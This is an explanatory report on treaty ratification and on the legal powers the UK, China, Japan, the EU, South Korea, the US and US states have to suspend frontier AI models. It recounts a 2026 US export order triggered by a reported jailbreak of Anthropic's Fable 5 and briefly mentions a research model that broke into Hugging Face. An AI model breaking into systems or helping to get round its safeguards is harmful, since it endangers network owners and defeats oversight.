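British ministers can sign and ratify treaties without a vote in Parliament. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, they must first put the treaty before both Houses for 21 days on which both are sitting, and can ratify if neither House objects. If only the Lords object, ministers can ratify after publishing their reasons. If the Commons object, ministers must publish their reasons and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can object again each time, so in theory they can block a treaty indefinitely.

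Members of Parliament often complain that this is too weak. Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026) records a Lords debate in March 2026 in which a speaker called it impossible to review a significant treaty in depth within 21 sitting days. In January 2024 the Lords voted against ratifying an asylum treaty with Rwanda until the government had put its promised safeguards in place, but the government ratified it that April.

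In an AI emergency, the procedure is more likely to be too slow than too quick. Its 21 sitting days take at least five weeks, and far longer if there is a recess. In exceptional cases, the 2010 act lets a minister ratify a treaty first and explain afterwards, but it does not define those cases. The procedure does not cover a treaty that binds the United Kingdom on signature, with no separate ratification.

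Ratifying a treaty does not change the law that British companies must obey. The clearest authority is a case about the International Tin Council, which the United Kingdom and other states had created by treaty to keep tin prices stable. The Council ran out of money in October 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers, who sued the member governments. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dismissed their claims. Under English law, only the Council owed the money. The judges could not enforce any duties that the treaty might have placed on member states, because Parliament had never made those duties part of domestic law.

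A British minister would need a statute to make a developer suspend a model, because the company could ignore an order that cited only a treaty. Parliament can legislate quickly. On a Saturday in April 2025, it passed an act in a single day that let ministers direct steel companies to keep their blast furnaces running. It would still be safer to pass the AI statute before ratifying the treaty, as British governments usually do, than to depend on Parliament meeting in time.

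If a statute conflicts with a treaty, British courts apply the statute. When its words are ambiguous, they presume that Parliament meant to respect the country's treaties. That presumption does not require ministers to follow a treaty when they use a broad power. In 1988 the government banned broadcasters from carrying the voices of people speaking for certain Northern Irish groups, including the IRA. Journalists argued that the Home Secretary had to use his powers consistently with the European Convention on Human Rights, which Parliament had not yet written into domestic law. The House of Lords rejected that argument in 1991. Similarly, if an AI statute said that ministers "may" suspend a model, they would be free not to, even if a treaty required it, so Parliament would have to write "must" to oblige them.

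UK ministers can normally leave a treaty as freely as they join one, but the UK Supreme Court found an exception in *Miller* (2017). After the Brexit referendum, the government planned to give notice of withdrawal from the EU without an act of Parliament. Gina Miller challenged this, and the court ruled for her by eight votes to three. The European Communities Act 1972 had made EU law a source of UK law, and ministers could not remove that source, or the rights that came with it, without an act of Parliament.

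*Miller* could apply if Parliament passed an AI act that took its rules directly from an international body, for example by applying each new compute threshold automatically. Leaving the treaty would then leave much of the act without effect, and a court might require Parliament's consent to the withdrawal. If the act instead gave a British regulator the power to stop models, that power would survive withdrawal and *Miller* would probably not apply.

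Non-binding texts such as the Paris Declaration do not go through the 21-day procedure, because the 2010 act defines a treaty as an agreement binding under international law. The government promises to treat these texts like other significant policy commitments and to give Parliament timely information, but a member complained in the same debate that information is not scrutiny, according to Parallel Parliament. A whistleblower at a British AI company could not sue for the confidential channel promised in the declaration. But if ministers later published a clear policy on how the channel would work, British courts might stop them from abandoning it unfairly.

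### China

China's treaty procedure law (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, 1990) gives the State Council, the central government, the power to conclude treaties. Important treaties also need approval from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions. The president then ratifies them. Central government departments can make some agreements within their own fields. China must leave a treaty by a procedure similar to the one it used to join.

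The Standing Committee must approve political treaties such as peace treaties, agreements on extradition and judicial assistance, and any agreement inconsistent with Chinese law. It must also approve an agreement if the parties have decided that it needs ratification. A plan to exchange incident reports with the United States might require only the State Council's approval. But if the plan obliged China to hand over information that its secrecy laws protect, the Standing Committee would have to approve it.

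The Communist Party makes the main decision before a treaty reaches the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Under rules in force since 2023, officials must report treaties that affect vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). Government lawyers must also check a draft for conflicts with Chinese law. An AI shutdown treaty would almost certainly go to the Party leadership. If the leadership supported it, the Standing Committee would be unlikely to refuse.

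The treaty might not automatically cover Hong Kong, where companies also run data centres. The central government must extend agreements on diplomacy and defence to the territory, but for other multilateral treaties it normally asks Hong Kong's government for its views first, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties*. A careful foreign negotiator would ask for the text to name Hong Kong.

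China's constitution does not specify whether treaties rank above statutes or whether courts may apply them. The law is clearest for foreign-related civil and commercial cases, such as a contract dispute between a Chinese and a German company. In December 2023, the Supreme People's Court (2023) issued guidance requiring judges in these cases to follow a treaty when it differs from Chinese law, unless China has made a reservation to the provision. Chinese courts had long done this in practice. In 2014, for example, the court applied the UN convention on international sales to a dispute between a Singaporean buyer and a German seller over petroleum coke.

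The guidance does not cover an official's order to a company to shut down a model, which is an administrative matter. The Supreme People's Court's 2002 rules for administrative cases about international trade give treaties less force. They require judges to apply Chinese law and, if a provision has more than one reasonable meaning, to choose the one that fits the treaty. By analogy, a judge might interpret an unclear Chinese AI regulation to fit a shutdown treaty, but would be unlikely to order a regulator to act because of the treaty alone.

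Chinese judges must not apply a treaty, even in a commercial case, if doing so would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 extends a similar limit to everything the state does under treaties. Under Article 31, as translated in Xinhua's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), implementing a treaty "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". Article 30 requires China to fulfil its treaties in good faith and forbids treaties that conflict with the constitution.

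In *China's Foreign Relations Law*, Rudolf (2023) considers Article 31 the law's most worrying provision because its terms are vague and officials could change what they regard as harm. This is a serious worry for an AI treaty because a government can easily describe its leading model as a matter of national security. Article 31 would not excuse China under international law, but it would give a Chinese regulator a domestic legal reason not to issue a shutdown order, and foreign governments could not ask a Chinese court to overrule the regulator.

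EU law also limits international obligations, as *Kadi* shows. But a company can use the EU's limits to challenge its own government in court, whereas Article 31 mainly protects the state's interests.

Security Council measures take effect in China more directly. Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law requires China to carry out the Council's binding sanctions and related measures. The foreign ministry publishes a notice, and every organisation and person in Chinese territory must then comply. If the Council ordered states to stop hosting a particular model, and China did not veto the resolution, China could use this procedure to bind cloud companies such as Alibaba without a new statute.

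A declaration has no force of its own in a Chinese court, but Chinese officials could carry out a political promise through the country's AI rules. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2023 guidance, if the parties to a contract cite a treaty that does not yet bind China, judges may use it to settle their rights and obligations. A foreign developer licensing a model to a Chinese company could therefore write such a treaty's suspension rules into the licence. A Chinese court could enforce those rules unless they broke mandatory Chinese law or harmed China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

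### Japan

Japan's Cabinet concludes treaties, and Article 73 of the constitution requires it to obtain approval from the Diet, the national parliament. Read literally, this would cover every minor technical agreement. In February 1974 the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, told a parliamentary committee that the government would seek approval for three kinds of agreement:

- those that require Japan to pass a new law or keep an existing one;
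- those that commit it to spending beyond the budget or existing law;
- politically important ones that set out basic relations between states and require ratification.

Japan's Cabinet can conclude an agreement alone if existing laws and budgets allow it to carry the agreement out. It could probably set up an incident hotline this way. A promise to shut down models would need the Diet's approval if it required a new law or prevented the Diet from repealing an existing one. If the upper house rejects a treaty or does not vote on it within 30 days, the lower house's approval is enough. The government obtained approval for the 1960 security treaty with the United States this way.

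Article 98 of the constitution requires Japan to observe its treaties faithfully. Courts and most scholars take this to mean that treaties become part of Japanese law once the government publishes them, and rank above statutes but below the constitution. In a 1993 criminal case, the Tokyo High Court refused to make a convicted foreigner pay for his interpreter. A Japanese statute allowed courts to recover trial costs from people they convicted, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guaranteed him a free interpreter.

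Claims based on vaguer treaty provisions have failed. In 1989 Japan's Supreme Court ruled on the case of a blind woman who had become Japanese in 1970. The law denied her a disability pension because she had been a foreigner in 1959, and she relied on the right to social security in another UN covenant. The court held that the provision gave the state a political responsibility to advance social security but gave her no specific right. A judge could more easily apply an AI clause that named a model and set a fixed deadline, but an official would still need a statute to penalise a company that refused to obey.

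Japanese courts are reluctant to hold politically sensitive treaties unconstitutional. In 1959 the Supreme Court declined to strike down the security treaty then in force with the United States, under which American troops were stationed in Japan. It reasoned that judges should leave such a highly political treaty to the government and the Diet unless it was clearly unconstitutional. If Japan and the United States signed an AI treaty as part of their security alliance, a Japanese developer would therefore have little chance of overturning the treaty but could still challenge how officials applied it.

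Japan signed the Paris Declaration without needing the Diet's approval, and it contains nothing that courts can enforce. The declaration may still have some influence through Japan's 2025 act on AI, which requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with the spirit of international norms. The act does not penalise developers who ignore the guidelines.

### The systems compared

Canada and India both need legislation before a treaty changes domestic law, but they differ in who can pass it. In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck down federal laws that carried out labour conventions, because working conditions were a matter for the provinces. A federal law carrying out an AI treaty could face the same objection if it covered provincial subjects. Article 253 of India's constitution lets the national parliament legislate for any treaty, even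 on subjects that normally belong to the states. South Korea's constitution gives treaties the same effect as domestic law. In 2005 the country's Supreme Court used a WTO agreement to strike down a provincial rule that favoured local produce in school lunches.

| | Who concludes | Legislature's role | Can courts apply it directly? | What prevails in a conflict | Effect of a non-binding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
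| European Union | The Council, with member states if the agreement is mixed | Parliament must consent in most fields where it legislates | Yes, if the clause is clear, precise and complete and the agreement allows it | The founding treaties and fundamental rights, then the agreement, then EU legislation and national law | None alone, but EU legislation can refer to it |
| United Kingdom | Ministers | No vote needed, but the Commons can block ratification | No | The statute | None, though ministers may have to honour a policy based on it |
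| China | The State Council | The Standing Committee approves important treaties | Mainly in foreign-related civil and commercial cases | The treaty in those cases, unless it harms sovereignty, security or the public interest; unsettled elsewhere | None in court, but officials can act on it |
| Japan | The Cabinet | The Diet approves agreements that meet the 1974 criteria | Yes, if the clause is precise | The constitution, then the treaty, then statutes | None in court, but it can shape official guidelines |
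| Canada | The federal government | No vote needed; the government normally shows treaties to the Commons for 21 sitting days | No | The statute | At most, an aid to interpretation |
| India | The national government | No vote to conclude, but Parliament must legislate to change people's rights | Rarely | The statute | At most, an aid to interpretation |
| South Korea | The president | The National Assembly approves the types listed in the constitution | Yes, if the clause is precise | The constitution, then usually the later or more specific of treaty and statute | None alone |

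## The powers governments already have to stop a model

Governments differ widely in what they can already order a developer to do. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Chinese and South Korean regulators can stop AI services that break their rules, while British ministers would have to adapt a law meant for other emergencies. In June 2026 the United States stopped two frontier models with export controls, which had never covered access to an AI model.

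### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A smaller group of customers received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos models, so it built Fable 5 to refuse many cybersecurity requests. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test those safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

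A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to the administration. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

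At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

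Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order allowed no time to build such a check. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

The company obeyed but objected publicly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. It accepted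 that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent statutory process.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right about the danger, because the government never published its evidence. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, while more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done that assessment, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models.

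Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. Lutnick could change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

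Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reported that a letter of 30 June to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, confirmed that exports and transfers to foreign nationals no longer needed a licence. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

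### Whether export law allowed it

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. The bureau usually does this by publishing rules, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once. This letter was new in covering every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had sent earlier letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

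Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that the letter cited. One regulates exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this use of the models. But the order also covered a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 for spreadsheets, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

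The other provision lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members put twelve questions to Lutnick. They asked whether he had consulted other departments and given public notice, as the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler testified in July that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His testimony describes the bureau's usual practice with such letters but does not settle what the emerging-technology provision requires.

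The hardest legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers while users sent questions and received answers. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. In 2016, however, the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not, on its own, a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

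The government's best reply is that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay finds the reply weak because giving a foreigner the compiled version of an ordinary program, which is the version computers run, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

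Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and separates three things it might control:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, but a control on them would affect only the few foreigners who handle them, such as Anthropic's own researchers.
- **Particular answers.** An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool could itself be controlled technology.
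- **All use of the model.** This is the least certain, since export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote use. Its members evidently doubted that existing law already covered such use. Commerce therefore had a plausible case for restricting certain dangerous uses of Fable 5, but a much weaker one for cutting off every foreign user.

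No court settled the matter before the government lifted the order. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of suing. A company called Legion Legaltech did sue, on 23 June, arguing in part that IEEPA's exception for informational materials covered the models. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a developer suing over a future order would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute or, as with other shutdown orders, violated the Constitution.

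### What an export order can stop

Because of the letter, users worldwide lost access to two models within hours. No treaty was involved, and other governments did not have to agree to the order or enforce it. It worked because the developer was in the United States, controlled the servers' software, and complied.

The order still applied only to foreigners. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because it could not tell which of its customers were American. A developer that verified nationality could comply with the next such order while keeping its model online for tens of millions of people in the United States. If the model were dangerous because it might attack hospital networks, an American user could still trigger an attack.

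An export order also does little about models in development. If Lutnick had sent OpenAI a similar letter in early July, it might have barred foreign employees from working with the research model that broke into Hugging Face, but American employees could have continued the tests. A country that wanted to keep a treaty promise to halt training or internal use would need a different power.

The speed of the order alarmed countries that depended on the models. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for the EU to build its own AI. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, expects such reactions. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he recalls that strict American controls on goods such as night-vision equipment and communications satellites encouraged other countries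 to develop alternatives. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and harmful to global safety. An agreement with set criteria would help, because allies would at least know in advance what could make them lose access.

The administration can also ask developers to restrict a model voluntarily. An executive order from early June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before wider release. Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the process was not ideal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the scheme. A president could probably carry out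 a short suspension under an international agreement by making such a request, backed by the threat of an export letter, but the arrangement would last only as long as the president wanted it to.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and its AI Office carries out most of the enforcement. If regulators in Spain wanted a model off the market under these rules, they would have to ask the Commission to act.

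The act puts the heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A contested case would normally go through the following steps:

1. **A warning.** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The office can also start without one.
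2. **A request for documents.** Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from the developer.
3. **An evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the documents do not show whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
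4. **A dialogue.** The office may discuss remedies with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.
5. **A measure.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" these measures, but the request is an order in practice because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that refuses. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the developer can ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce the fine.

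It is not entirely clear what the Commission must find before it orders a withdrawal. Before ordering a developer to reduce a risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, and Article 93 requires only that measures be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could argue that this lets it withdraw a model quickly, on less evidence. A developer would reply that the most severe measure cannot require less evidence than a milder one. EU judges, who insist that restrictions be proportionate, would probably have some sympathy with the developer, so the Commission would be wise to complete an evaluation first.

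These steps could be too slow for a treaty with a 24-hour deadline. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Article 93 does not make a foreign or international finding sufficient on its own, though the AI Office could use one as evidence.

The Commission could not have used Article 93 against the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the act exempts research before release. Developers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The developer and foreign authorities would determine whether a withdrawal from the EU market had any effect elsewhere.

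The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model under Article 93 yet, but Italy's data protection authority has used privacy law to get a hosted model suspended nationwide. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, because it suspected that the company had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day, faster than the AI Act's normal procedure would allow, and restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices and an age check. However, privacy law would be of little use against a model that was dangerous only because it could break into computers.

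### China

China requires developers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, inspect a service and demand explanations of its training data and algorithms. If a developer breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. They can also have Chinese networks block a foreign service that does not comply.

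Regulators can find a breach of these rules more easily than in Europe, because the rules broadly ban content that threatens national security or social stability. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. For an accident inside a laboratory, officials would have to turn to the Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies to protect their networks and to respond to and report security incidents. Regulators can summon executives and demand that they remove a risk. In serious cases they can suspend the business, close its website or revoke its licence.

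China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It mentions AI for the first time and commits the state to monitoring AI risks, but it creates no separate procedure for shutting down a model. It also raises the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. That is a small sum for a large developer, so the government's power to suspend the company's business matters more.

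Chinese regulators have used these powers quickly against a major company. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, they opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app. People who already had the app could still book a car. Didi paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan under several laws the next year, and its app returned to the stores in January 2023. Beijing could treat an AI developer the same way if it wanted to honour an agreement, and the developer would have little chance of stopping it in court.

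### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced systems, those trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The act also applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korean users.

If the science ministry finds a breach, it can order the developer to stop or correct it. The ministry could reasonably use this power to halt a service whose developer had never assessed the risks. The power would be harder to use against a developer that had complied with the act but still produced a dangerous model, because there would be no breach. In the EU, the Commission can act on a systemic risk even without a breach.

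The penalty for ignoring the order is also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would normally impose fines. Foreign developers may cooperate anyway to protect their business in the country. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns about how the app handled personal data. Downloads resumed in April.

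### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-known government bodies for testing frontier models, but no British law lets the government stop a model. The institute works with developers by agreement and cannot compel a company to hand over a model or act on its findings.

Other British laws cover parts of the problem. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to order internet providers to block an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act. That act deals mainly with illegal and harmful content, so a model's hacking ability would not by itself give Ofcom a reason to act. Ministers can also control exports of software and technology, and could try to copy the American approach, though here too it is unclear whether remote use counts as an export. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill that included a power to direct operators of essential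 services, including large data centres, on national security grounds. The bill addressed threats to the operators' own systems, not the danger from a model running normally.

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers could make temporary regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament if an emergency threatened serious damage to people's welfare, for example by cutting off electricity or disrupting hospitals. They could do this only if the need was urgent, existing laws were inadequate and the regulations were proportionate. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven days if Parliament does not approve them, although ministers can make new ones. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months.

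No British government has made emergency regulations under the act, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A court might also find that a foreign panel's warning about a model did not amount to an emergency that was happening or about to happen. Emergency regulations are therefore a poor substitute for the AI statute that a shutdown treaty would require.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, instead of the usual 15 days. Unlike the American export rules and the EU's market rules, the law also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.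 The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model.

California's legislature had passed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The original version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. From January 2027, the act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

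State reports could help the federal government notice that it needs to act under an international agreement, but other countries would have to rely on the federal government for the suspension.

| | Authority | What allows it to act | What it can order | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department | A risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | A licence for exports and for transfers to foreign nationals; its reach over hosted models is disputed | For wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine; civil penalties for others |
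| European Union | European Commission | A breach of the duties for general-purpose models, or serious concern about a systemic risk | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | A breach of the rules on public AI services or network security | Correction or suspension; blocking of foreign services | Loss of business or licence; fines up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |
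| South Korea | Science ministry | A breach of the AI Basic Act | An end to the breach, or its correction | Up to 30 million won |
| United Kingdom | No dedicated authority; ministers in an emergency | An emergency threatening serious damage that existing law cannot handle | Temporary regulations, which could include a suspension | Up to three months in prison |
| California | Attorney general | A failure to publish or report as required | No power to suspend a model under the frontier law | Up to $1 million per violation |
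| New York, from 2027 | Attorney general | A failure to publish or report as required | No power to suspend a model under the frontier law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

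## Whether one country will enforce another's shutdown order

If a developer ignores a foreign regulator's order, the regulator could ask a court in the developer's own country to enforce it. The court would almost certainly refuse. Without an agreement, a shutdown order therefore has little force abroad unless the developer has something to lose in the country that issued it.

### Why courts refuse

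English courts have no jurisdiction over a claim that would enforce "a penal, revenue or other public law of a foreign State", even indirectly. The UK Supreme Court quoted this rule from a leading textbook in 2023, in a case that Denmark's tax authority had brought in London over almost £1.5 billion in tax refunds. The authority alleged that the people who claimed the refunds had owned no Danish shares and paid no Danish tax. The defendants argued that English courts do not collect foreign taxes. The court unanimously let the case go to trial, because the authority was trying to recover money it said it had lost to fraud, not to collect a tax.

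If an AI model damaged a foreign government's network, that government could probably sue the developer in England for the cost of repairs, as any other victim could. But it could not sue there to collect a regulator's fine or to have the model switched off.

Judges give two main reasons for the rule. First, a court that enforced a foreign regulatory order would extend another government's power into its own country. Second, judges would have to decide which foreign policies deserved their help. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1929 that such decisions affect relations between governments, which courts are not equipped to manage.

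The rule applies even between close allies. In 1988 Australia's highest court refused to enforce the British government's claim against the publisher of *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoirs, because Britain was asking it to protect the interests of a foreign security service.

Courts can still take a foreign prohibition into account as a fact. In 1920 English judges excused a company from paying an agreed freight charge in Barcelona because it exceeded the maximum under Spanish law. If Japan banned a model, a cloud company sued in London for refusing to run it in Japan could raise a similar defence. But the Japanese government could not use that defence to get an English court to order the model shut down.

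The newest general treaty on foreign judgments would not require countries to enforce a shutdown order from a regulator such as the European Commission. The *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), drawn up by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), covers civil and commercial judgments and excludes administrative matters (Article 1). It also applies only to court judgments.

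The convention is more useful to private victims. It has applied to the United Kingdom since 1 July 2025 and is now the main means by which British and EU courts recognise each other's judgments, according to Briggs's *The Hague Judgments Convention 2019*. A hospital that won a final judgment in France against a French developer could ask an English court to enforce it. An emergency injunction would not qualify, because the convention excludes interim measures. Neither the United States nor Japan was a party when the convention took effect for the United Kingdom.

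### Orders to remove content worldwide

No court appears to have ruled on a foreign order to shut down an AI model. The closest cases are about orders to remove search results or posts worldwide.

Equustek, a Canadian hardware company, accused a distributor, Datalink, of stealing its trade secrets. Datalink defied several court orders and left Canada, but kept selling online. Google removed more than 300 of Datalink's sites from google.ca, its Canadian search engine. In June 2014 a court in British Columbia ordered Google to remove Datalink's sites from its results worldwide.

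Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two in 2017. Google sold advertising in British Columbia, so the courts there had authority over the company and could restrict its conduct anywhere in the world. An order limited to Canada would have failed because Datalink could have kept finding customers elsewhere. The majority wrote, "The Internet has no borders," as quoted in Goodmans' *Global Effects of Google's Interlocutory Injunction*.

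Tomlinson (2017) points out in *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions, Supreme Court upholds worldwide Google blocking injunction* that Google had not claimed that obeying would cost it much. The majority added that Google could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law. The two dissenting judges objected that the supposedly temporary order had become permanent in practice, and that Equustek had other remedies.

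Google then asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), Judge Edward Davila granted a preliminary injunction against enforcing it. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. He did not decide whether the order violated the First Amendment or international comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws and authority. Equustek filed no opposition, which weakens the decision as a precedent.

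*The Unintended Equustek Effect* (Sookman, 2019) notes that Google took this ruling back to British Columbia but failed to have the order lifted. The judge there held that American law allowed Google to list the sites but did not require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law.

An AI developer would have more trouble relying on Section 230, because a model's answers are arguably the developer's own content. It would have stronger arguments under the First Amendment and the rule against enforcing foreign public law, which mattered less in a lawsuit between private companies. Even a Canadian court might hesitate to order a worldwide shutdown of a frontier model, because that is far more burdensome than hiding some links.

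French regulators tried something similar with privacy law. Europeans can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results of searches for their name. In May 2015 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google offered to hide them from users in the country where the person lived. The CNIL rejected the offer and fined Google €100,000.

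In *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that EU law required Google to remove disputed links to personal information only for searches made in the EU. The court noted that many countries do not recognise a right to have such links removed, and that EU legislators had not weighed privacy against the public's right to information outside the EU. EU law also had no procedure for cooperating with other governments on that question. France's highest administrative court cancelled Google's fine in 2020.

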